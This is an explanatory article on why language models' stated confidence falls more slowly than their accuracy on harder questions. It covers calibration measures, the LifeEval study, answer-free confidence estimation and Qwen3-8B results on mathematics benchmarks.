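# Why language models become more overconfident on harder questions

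## Confidence, calibration, error ranking and difficulty

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate answers one small piece of text at a time. They can also give a confidence for each answer, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. People and software use this estimate to decide which answers to check. The estimate is useful for this only if it matches the model's actual success rate, but on hard questions it often doesn't fall as much as the success rate does.

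Suppose a model states 90% confidence on both an easy question and a hard one. If it gets 90% of questions like the first right but only 60% of questions like the second, its confidence is accurate on the easy questions and 30 percentage points too high on the hard ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports a similar pattern. Six models answered questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time when the answer took two linked look-ups, and 66.7% of the time when it took five. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The 66.7% is a rough figure because only seven questions needed five look-ups, and each was run three times.

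Two faults could produce such a result. The same confidence number may no longer correspond to the same accuracy as it did on easier questions, or the model may have become worse at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. To tell these faults apart, we need to know where the confidence number comes from and then measure each fault separately.

### Three sources of a confidence number

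Verbalized confidence is the probability of being right that a model states in its output. The simplest prompt in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asks for an answer and a confidence together. Another puts the question and the finished answer into a fresh session and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers the model ten worded classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Stated confidences tend to cluster around certain values. Xiong and colleagues found that models of the GPT-4 generation mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five in 91.4% of their reports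 on one test, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%.

Token-level confidence comes from the model's internal arithmetic. A token is a word or part of a word, and at every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read off the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to one:

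Pᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) measures confidence in a free-form answer by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and computing P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). Token probabilities can be high for a false claim if each word follows naturally from the last, as in Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows." Michael and colleagues found that if the model has already written in its working that the answer is C, the probability of the letter C afterwards mostly reflects that sentence. Some companies also withhold token probabilities altogether.

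Sampling agreement needs no inside access. The researcher asks the same question k times and counts how often the answer recurs:

agreement = (samples giving this answer) / k

If seven out of ten sampled answers are 1912, that answer gets a score of 70%. Matta and colleagues drew sixteen samples per question and used a language model to group answers that differed only in wording. They state that agreement measures how stable the model's output is, and that treating it as a probability of being right requires a further assumption. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all sixteen samples scores 100%. The scale is also coarse when there are few samples, as Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) note in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. With two samples, the most common answer can score only 50% or 100%.

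These signals can differ widely on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found mean verbalized confidence 25 to 60 points above mean token-level confidence. A finding about "the model's confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which signal was measured.

### The measures, on ten answers

Take a model that answers ten questions with these results:

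| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60. Mean confidence is (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.70. Overconfidence is the difference:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

A negative value would mean underconfidence.

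The calibration curve plots the last column of the table against the first. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 90% of the answers to which it gave 90%, on 70% of those to which it gave 70%, and so on. Here the curve lies below that line at 90% and 70% and above it at 30%. (A lower success rate can pull the whole curve down by itself, even if the model separates right from wrong answers as well as before.)

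Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the curve into one number. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With N answers in all, and nₖ answers, accuracy aₖ and mean confidence cₖ in bin k:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ| = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, which removes its sign. If we keep the signs, the sum is 0.06 + 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.10, which equals the overconfidence. ECE is larger because it adds the underconfident bin's 0.04 instead of subtracting it. Michael and colleagues report overconfidence alongside ECE for this reason.

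RMS (root mean square) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the root, which makes large gaps count for more:

RMS error = √( Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − cₖ)² ) = √0.033 ≈ 0.18

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports this version. Both errors depend on how the answers are binned. Matta and colleagues divide the confidence scale into twenty equal intervals, while *AssertBench* (2025) sorts the answers by confidence and puts fifty in each bin. With fifty answers per bin, all ten answers above would share one bin, and the RMS error would drop from 0.18 to 0.10 with no change in the model. Small differences between papers may therefore come from binning.

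The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² = 0.258

Lower is better. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a split that Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts. With ā for overall accuracy:

- calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² = 0.033
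- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² = 0.015
- outcome uncertainty = ā(1 − ā) = 0.240

The score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.033 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.258, though the parts may not add up exactly when confidences vary within a bin. Calibration error here is the square of the RMS error. Resolution is large when success rates differ widely between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Siegert calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. This forecast fails that test, and a model that had given 60% confidence all ten times would have scored better, at 0.240.

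AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures error ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 90% beats three wrong ones and ties with one, scoring 3.5 points. The two right answers at 70% score 2 points each, and the one at 30% scores half a point. The total is 15 out of 24, or 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

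### Good calibration with no ranking, and the reverse

Keep the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and change only the confidence attached to them:

| Confidence on the ten answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% or 30%, as above | +0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 85% on all | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 35% on all | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
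| 99% on the right ones, 98% on the wrong ones | +0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 |

A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for identifying its mistakes. Matta and colleagues use this constant predictor as their first argument against judging confidence by calibration alone. The last row shows the opposite case (with one bin for all confidences above 90%). Its confidences are far too high, but anyone who knew to set a threshold between 98% and 99% would catch every error. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the first row would leave it at 0.625.

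ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the two middle rows, stating 85% confidence throughout and stating 35% throughout both give an ECE of 0.25. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is 100% if every answer is right and zero if every answer is wrong. Resolution doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a completely reversed predictor, which gives full confidence to every wrong answer and none to every right one, reaches the highest possible resolution, although its AUROC is 0.

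*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of question fell from 0.657 to 0.612 after fine-tuning with a method meant to improve calibration.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions as well as the model, and this matters most for the hard-question problem. Suppose the model that always says 60% takes a test where it gets 90% of the easy half right and 30% of the hard half. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but underconfident by 30 points on the easy half and overconfident by 30 points on the hard half. AUROC depends on the mix of questions too, because a model can score well just by recognising which questions are hard. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) removed that advantage by comparing only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores. Verbalized confidence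 still reached an average AUROC of 0.74, so it carried some information about the individual attempt.

### What counts as a hard question

Unless otherwise stated, difficulty means one minus the model's success rate. For a set of questions, this is one minus accuracy. For a single question, measuring it requires repeated attempts. If a model answers a question correctly three times in ten, the question's difficulty for that model is 0.7. Guessing makes accuracy harder to compare between tests with different numbers of options. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of options. With this correction, an accuracy of 55% becomes 0.1 on a true-or-false test and 0.5 on a ten-option test.

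This definition is a problem because accuracy is also used to calculate overconfidence. If we split the ten answers above into right and wrong and call the wrong ones "hard", overconfidence is 65 points on the hard group and −27 on the easy group, but we learn nothing about the model from that difference. A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on whether these answers were correct avoids this problem.

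Other models are one such source. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Newer models not used in the fit also did worse as the rated difficulty rose, which supports the ratings. But the ratings describe the typical model, and a particular model may have good reason to be confident on questions that most models get wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) therefore distinguishes a question's difficulty from a model's confidence.

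Human ratings, such as school grade or an expert's judgment, are the most familiar measure of difficulty and probably the least dependable for language models. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human-based measures and their model-based scores. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of school mathematics problems and at −0.08 on a set of competition problems.

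Part of the explanation is that people and models fail for different reasons. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared them on elementary tasks. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on pictures (84%), while 18 recent models scored 98% on the mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Only the order of the categories is informative, because the question sets differed and the researchers had picked questions that trip models up. Three of four people made mistakes when listing the capital letters in a sentence, whereas models miscounted objects in images. On French trivia topics that models knew poorly, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models were near chance even on beginner questions, while people's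 accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert level. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled more than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry.

How difficult people find a question still helps predict how well models do on some tasks. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

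Many studies compare an easy benchmark with a hard one. This takes little work and is often the only comparison possible with the available data, but the benchmarks usually also differ in subject, format and number of options, any of which might affect confidence.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which the difficulty of each question is known before any model answers. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then guesses the age of death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the highest success rate any guess could achieve, and difficulty is one minus that rate. The wording barely changes between easy and hard questions. However, LifeEval's questions are hard because nobody can reliably predict when a person will die, so the test doesn't cover questions that are hard only for those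 who never learned the answer, such as the date of an obscure event.

### The review threshold

Operators often use confidence to decide which answers a person should check. They set a threshold, send every answer below it to a reviewer and accept the rest. The accepted error rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With the ten answers above and a threshold of 80%, four answers are accepted and one of them is wrong, so the accepted error rate is 25% and the reviewer reads six answers. Lowering the threshold to 50% leaves the reviewer only two answers to read, but three of the eight accepted answers are wrong, which raises the rate to 37.5%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without a human reviewer. Its system answers directly when its scores clear set thresholds and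 otherwise searches for evidence or reflects further. Operators can use calibration to predict the error rate above a given threshold, while error ranking limits how many mistakes any threshold can catch for a given amount of reviewing. A threshold that suited easy questions can fail on hard ones if calibration or error ranking changes.

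## Confidence that falls more slowly than accuracy

Overconfidence grows with difficulty whenever a model's confidence falls by less than its accuracy. Suppose that a model's mean confidence on a set of questions follows a straight line:

mean confidence = c + b × accuracy

The slope b is the number of points by which confidence changes when accuracy changes by one point. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the overconfidence:

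overconfidence = c − (1 − b) × accuracy

If b is below 1, overconfidence rises by 1 − b points for every point of accuracy the model loses. It reaches zero at an accuracy of c / (1 − b), and on easier sets than that the model is underconfident. With c = 40 points and b = 0.5, the crossover is at 80%:

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 88% | −8 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
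| 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 30% | 55% | +25 |

Between the first row and the last, the model's confidence falls by 33 points and its accuracy by 66. Psychologists documented the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The line describes only averages, so a model with b = 0.5 could have good or bad error ranking within each set.

### Eleven models on five ordinary tests

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on five existing question sets, following a plan they had registered in advance. There were five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. On multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned briefly, picked an option and gave a probability for every option. The researchers used the probability it gave its chosen option as its confidence.

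Overall, they report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Their results for each set, averaged here over the 11 models, show that this gap combines overconfidence on some tests with underconfidence on others:

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
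| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.5% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

If every set counts equally, mean confidence is 84% and mean accuracy is 77%, so the size of the overall gap depends on the weighting. From SciQ to LSAT-AR, accuracy falls by 38 points and confidence by only 7. HaluEval doesn't fit the comparison well because the models didn't answer anything themselves, and the 52.1% is the share of supplied answers that were true.

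The LSAT-AR average hides two very different groups. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven models got 37% right on average and stated 78%. Both groups answered the same 86 puzzles, so the wording and subject can't explain why one group was overconfident by 41 points and the other slightly underconfident. The puzzles were hard for one group and easy for the other, and the first group's confidence was only 16 points lower. (The researchers started with 230 puzzles but kept only those for which every model gave a usable answer.)

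The gap can be even larger in weaker models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, models that got 16% to 29% of MMLU-Pro questions right had a mean stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

### LifeEval, step by step

The five tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Models were almost as accurate on SAT-EN as on SciQ, for example, but their confidence was nine points lower on SAT-EN. LifeEval avoids this problem by asking only about age at death.

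Once a model has guessed an age and stated its confidence of being within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, Michael and colleagues calculate the true probability from the life tables. They add up the chances of death at every age within the range:

true probability = Σ (chance of surviving to age i) × (risk of dying at age i)

Suppose a model guesses that an 80-year-old will die at 81, give or take one year, and the risks of dying at 80, 81 and 82 are 10%, 11% and 12% for people who reach those ages. The person's chances of dying at each age are then 0.10, 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.099 and 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.12 = 0.096. The guess therefore has a 29.5% chance of being right, so a model that stated 50% confidence would be overconfident by 20.5 percentage points.

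The models' guesses were close to the best possible. The best guesses would have had a 56.8% chance of being right on average, and ten of the eleven models reached 53% to 55%. Differences in overconfidence therefore come almost entirely from the confidence numbers.

With a range of one year, the hardest setting, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by 24.6 points. With a range of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. On a line through these two results, confidence falls by 0.56 points (46.3 / 82.4) for each point the true probability falls, and the two are equal at about 66%.

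For each model, the researchers also measured how many points overconfidence rises for each point of difficulty. This coefficient, roughly 1 − b in the line above, is near 0 when confidence falls about as fast as accuracy and near 1 when confidence hardly moves. The mean was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models.

| Model | Type | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
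|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 |
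| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |

Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average and barely lowered it on harder questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were both about 10 points overconfident on average. Gemini's confidence was too high overall but tracked difficulty fairly well, while DeepSeek-V3's barely changed with difficulty. Subtracting 10 points from every confidence would therefore largely fix Gemini's overconfidence but leave DeepSeek-V3 far too confident on hard questions.

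The life tables are public, so some models may have memorised them. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in more than 70% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. Among answers with no such evidence, the mean coefficients were similar to those for all answers, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. But only 35 to 45 answers remained from each of those three reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives the firmest evidence that a reasoning model can do well without recalling the tables, because 692 of its answers remained and its coefficient was 0.177.

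LifeEval rules out two explanations that could apply to other tests. Its questions weren't selected for having stumped models, a practice that would lower accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence. Its probabilities come directly from life tables, so a wrong answer key can't make good answers look bad.

However, a model can tell from a LifeEval question how hard it is, since a one-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year range. LifeEval therefore mainly tests whether a model can estimate a probability. On most hard questions, a model has to notice that its own memory or reasoning has failed, and the wording may give no hint of that. A model that estimates probabilities well may still miss these failures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 adjusted well to difficulty on LifeEval but was overconfident by 39 points on the logic puzzles.

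LifeEval also covers only verbalized confidence, and other signals may follow difficulty more or less closely. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* compared several signals on two sets of 500 mathematics problems, measuring difficulty by other models' error rates. Disagreement among sampled answers correlated with difficulty at about 0.51, compared with about 0.25 for uncertainty in the token probabilities. These correlations show how consistently each signal changes with difficulty, but not how much it changes.

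### Asking for confidence before the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether producing an answer makes a model less sensitive to difficulty. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a test written by PhD holders and PhD students.

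In the standard prompt, the model gave a confidence with each answer. In the researchers' alternative, called answer-free confidence estimation, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could get right, then answered them in response to a separate prompt. A third version asked for the same estimate out of ten together with the answers. Comparing the last two shows the effect of leaving out the answers, because both ask for one number per ten questions. The table gives the calibration error in points for an easy set and a hard one:

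| Model and set | Accuracy, standard prompt | ECE, confidence with each answer | ECE, estimate with ten answers | ECE, estimate without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, college biology | 95.7% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, expert chemistry | 35.0% | 48.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, college biology | 87.1% | 4.2 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert chemistry | 32.2% | 51.8 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
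| Llama 3 70B, college biology | 90.0% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, expert chemistry | 30.6% | 50.7 | 47.2 | 22.2 |

With the standard prompt, all three models were well calibrated in college biology and badly calibrated in expert chemistry. GPT-4o got 35% of the chemistry questions right, and its average stated confidence was about 84% if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Asking for confidence without answers cut the calibration error in chemistry by more than half for every model. In biology it made Claude's and Llama's calibration worse, and Xu and colleagues note that the method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

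The method made GPT-4o's confidence fall more steeply as questions got harder. Claude's and Llama's confidence stayed relatively flat across difficulty levels, so much of their improvement came from lower confidence overall, which helps calibration on hard questions but hurts it on easy ones.

GPT-4o also answered 100 questions from each of two open-ended tests. With the standard prompt, it got 74% right on Natural Questions and stated an average confidence of 77%. On SimpleQA, a harder test of short factual questions, it got 31% right but stated an average confidence of 87%. The slope is negative because its confidence was higher on the test where its accuracy was lower. Without answers, its estimate for SimpleQA dropped to 25%, while its accuracy in that condition was 36%.

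A reviewer can't tell from a single estimate for ten questions which answers to check. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models for a probability on each question, once before answering and once after. The later estimate was better in nearly all settings. On mathematics, the mean ECE of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.29 before answering to 0.21 afterwards, and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Five open models improved less, with ECE falling from 0.33 to 0.28 and AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62.

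These results are compatible because the two estimates measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026) defines confidence before answering as the chance that the model will solve the problem, and confidence afterwards as the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, 60% is the correct confidence for every attempt. Afterwards, an ideal estimate would be high for the six correct answers and low for the four wrong ones. The model has more information after answering, but it can fail to use it and state a high number by default. The older models that Xu and colleagues tested seem to have done this on hard questions, although the two experiments also differ in their prompts and question sets.

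### Questions that no model could answer

A straight line of confidence against accuracy with a slope below 1 predicts the most overconfidence where accuracy is lowest. This prediction fails in the limiting case, questions with unknowable answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Fifty of these asked for facts that no model could have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

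With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time. At that accuracy, the example line at the start of this section would give a confidence of 52.5%. The stronger models instead stated about 25% confidence and were right slightly more often than that, probably because some of the wrong options were less plausible than the right one. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model in the test, was slightly underconfident on these questions.

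The same model was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about exact words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a *Harry Potter* chapter. Those questions look answerable, whereas any answer about a kiosk on a given day is plainly a guess. The prompt also defined 25 as a random guess among four options. Low accuracy therefore doesn't produce overconfidence by itself. A model can avoid overconfidence if it can detect that it lacks the answer, though fifty questions by one author are a narrow test of that ability.

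### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the effect. A model has only imperfect clues to how hard a question is, so a sensible estimate lies somewhere between what the clues suggest and how well the model usually does. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, give a formula for people estimating their score on a quiz they have just taken:

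expected score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × signal

The signal is the person's impression of how the quiz went. The weight w on the prior expectation lies between 0 and 1, and should be larger when the impression is less reliable. If the impression is right on average, the average estimate follows the line from the start of the section, with b = 1 − w. With a prior expectation of 70% and w = 0.5, the average estimate is 60% on a quiz where the true score is 50%, and 80% on one where it is 90%. The person is overconfident on the hard quiz and underconfident on the easy one, even though the estimates make good use of the available information.

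This explanation suits questions whose difficulty is hard to see. It works less well for the chat models on LifeEval, where the width of the range stated in the question is a clear clue to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 still gave wide and narrow ranges nearly the same confidence.

Random error can also produce the pattern. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) argued that error in judgments could account for both overconfidence and underconfidence in studies of people. Luck in the test scores has a similar effect. A judge who has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, and always reports 75% confidence, might get 13 of 20 questions right on one test and appear overconfident by 10 points, then get 17 of 20 right on the next and appear underconfident by 10.

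Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that the effect appears across a series of tests exactly when

SD(confidence) × correlation(confidence, accuracy) < SD(accuracy)

where SD is the standard deviation of the test averages. This is the same as saying that b is below 1. Merkle shows that nearly all realistic judges meet this condition, including perfectly calibrated ones, and concludes that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. Its size is still informative when the true probabilities are available, as LifeEval's range from 0.053 to 0.996 shows.

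Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, separate two measurement artefacts from lasting differences between confidence and accuracy. One is chance variation in scores. The other comes from the ends of the confidence scale, since someone who is certain can only err downwards when reporting their confidence. When the researchers corrected for both in studies of people answering two-option general-knowledge questions, the tendency to be more overconfident on harder questions almost disappeared.

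Luck explains much less of the language-model results. The standard error is about 5 points for a model that gets 37% of 86 logic puzzles right, but the seven models that found the puzzles hard were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. LifeEval scores each guess by its true probability, which removes luck from the scores. The ends of the scale could still account for some of the underconfidence at the 20-year range.

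Whether a user keeps seeing this overconfidence depends on why the questions are hard. If someone calls a batch hard only because the model happened to score badly on it, part of the overconfidence is luck and will probably shrink on the next batch. If the questions are hard for a lasting reason, such as their subject or the number of steps they need, the overconfidence will return each time, even if regression to the mean explains it. For example, a model that behaves like the quiz-taker above has the right average confidence for an even mix of easy and hard questions, but a user who sends only hard ones will see 60% confidence and get wrong answers to half of them.

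## Mathematics, from competition problems to open conjectures

Mathematics problems range from school exercises to conjectures that nobody has settled, and a program or an expert can check the answers. Three research groups have measured the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2025, on competition problems of rising difficulty. In August 2026, a fourth group asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to predict which open conjectures it could settle.

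### Qwen3-8B on seven benchmarks

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives results for Qwen3-8B on each benchmark, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH-500 contains 500 high-school competition problems, and OlympiadBench is harder. The AIME, an American invitational exam for strong high-school students, has 30 problems a year. MinervaMath consists of undergraduate questions in science and mathematics. The model answered each AIME problem 32 times and every other problem four times, stating a confidence each time. ECE is in percentage points:

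| Benchmark | Pass rate before | ECE before | Pass rate after | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 3.4 | 94.7% | 3.0 | 0.68 |
| MATH-500 | 84.5% | 13.3 | 89.5% | 8.4 | 0.68 |
| OlympiadBench | 61.4% | 33.3 | 61.4% | 34.9 | 0.73 |
| AIME 2024 | 48.2% | 42.5 | 52.9% | 41.2 | 0.82 |
| MinervaMath | 47.5% | 47.7 | 52.9% | 43.5 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2026 | 42.5% | 48.1 | 48.2% | 45.9 | 0.81 |
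| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 52.8 | 43.4% | 49.0 | 0.85 |

Before training, ECE rises each time the pass rate falls. Mean confidence can't exceed the pass rate plus ECE, because ECE is always at least as large as the amount by which mean confidence exceeds the pass rate. Mean confidence was therefore at most 97.7% on GSM8K and 87.8% on AIME 2025. The true means are probably close to these limits, since fewer than one in twenty responses on a large set of training problems had a stated confidence below 50%.

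If so, the pass rate fell by 59 points between GSM8K and AIME 2025, while mean confidence fell by about 10 points. That is a slope of roughly 0.17, much flatter than the eleven models' average of 0.56 on LifeEval.

Training that also rewards accurate confidence reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A version of Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 90.8% on MATH-500 and 51.8% on MinervaMath, a drop of about 39 points. Its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points, from about 84.5% to 74.8%. It was underconfident by about 6 points on the easier benchmark and overconfident by 23 on the harder one. Raising or lowering all its confidences by the same amount would have made its calibration worse on one of the two benchmarks.

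### Error ranking moves independently of accuracy

AUROC, in the last column of the table, doesn't follow the other columns. After training, it was 0.68 on GSM8K, where the model got nearly everything right, and 0.81 to 0.85 on the three AIME sets, where it got about half right. MinervaMath had the lowest AUROC, at 0.61, despite having the same pass rate as AIME 2024. The untrained model's pass rates on those two benchmarks were also within a point of each other, but its AUROC was 0.61 on MinervaMath and 0.82 on AIME 2024. Both sets were hard for the model and had large calibration errors, but its confidence was much better at picking out its mistakes on AIME 2024.

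Part of the AIME advantage may come from the mix of problems. Each exam ranges from fairly easy to very hard, so a model can raise its AUROC just by recognising the hard problems. Each set also has only 30 problems, so small differences between years mean little, even with 32 attempts per problem.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning mode switched off, which made the AIME much harder for it. They measured both verbalized confidence and token-level confidence computed over the whole response. The pass rates below come from the runs with verbalized confidence, and those from the token-level runs were up to six points higher:

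| Benchmark | Pass rate | ECE, verbalized | AUROC, verbalized | ECE, token-level | AUROC, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 11.5 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 0.74 |
| AMC 2023 | 61.8% | 37.0 | 0.57 | 20.4 | 0.83 |
| AMC 2024 | 43.3% | 49.2 | 0.63 | 32.9 | 0.76 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8% | 53.4 | 0.67 | 46.1 | 0.75 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.3% | 66.5 | 0.61 | 48.6 | 0.80 |

Students qualify for the AIME through the AMC, which is easier. Calibration error grew about sixfold for both signals between the first row and the last, but AUROC did not fall for either. Token-level confidence had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than verbalized confidence on every set, but both signals were far too high on the AIME.

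*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B, with results averaged over three runs. The model's accuracy fell from 82% on MATH-500 to 14% on AIME 2026, and its ECE rose from 12 to 75 points. Its AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.67 on all seven test sets.

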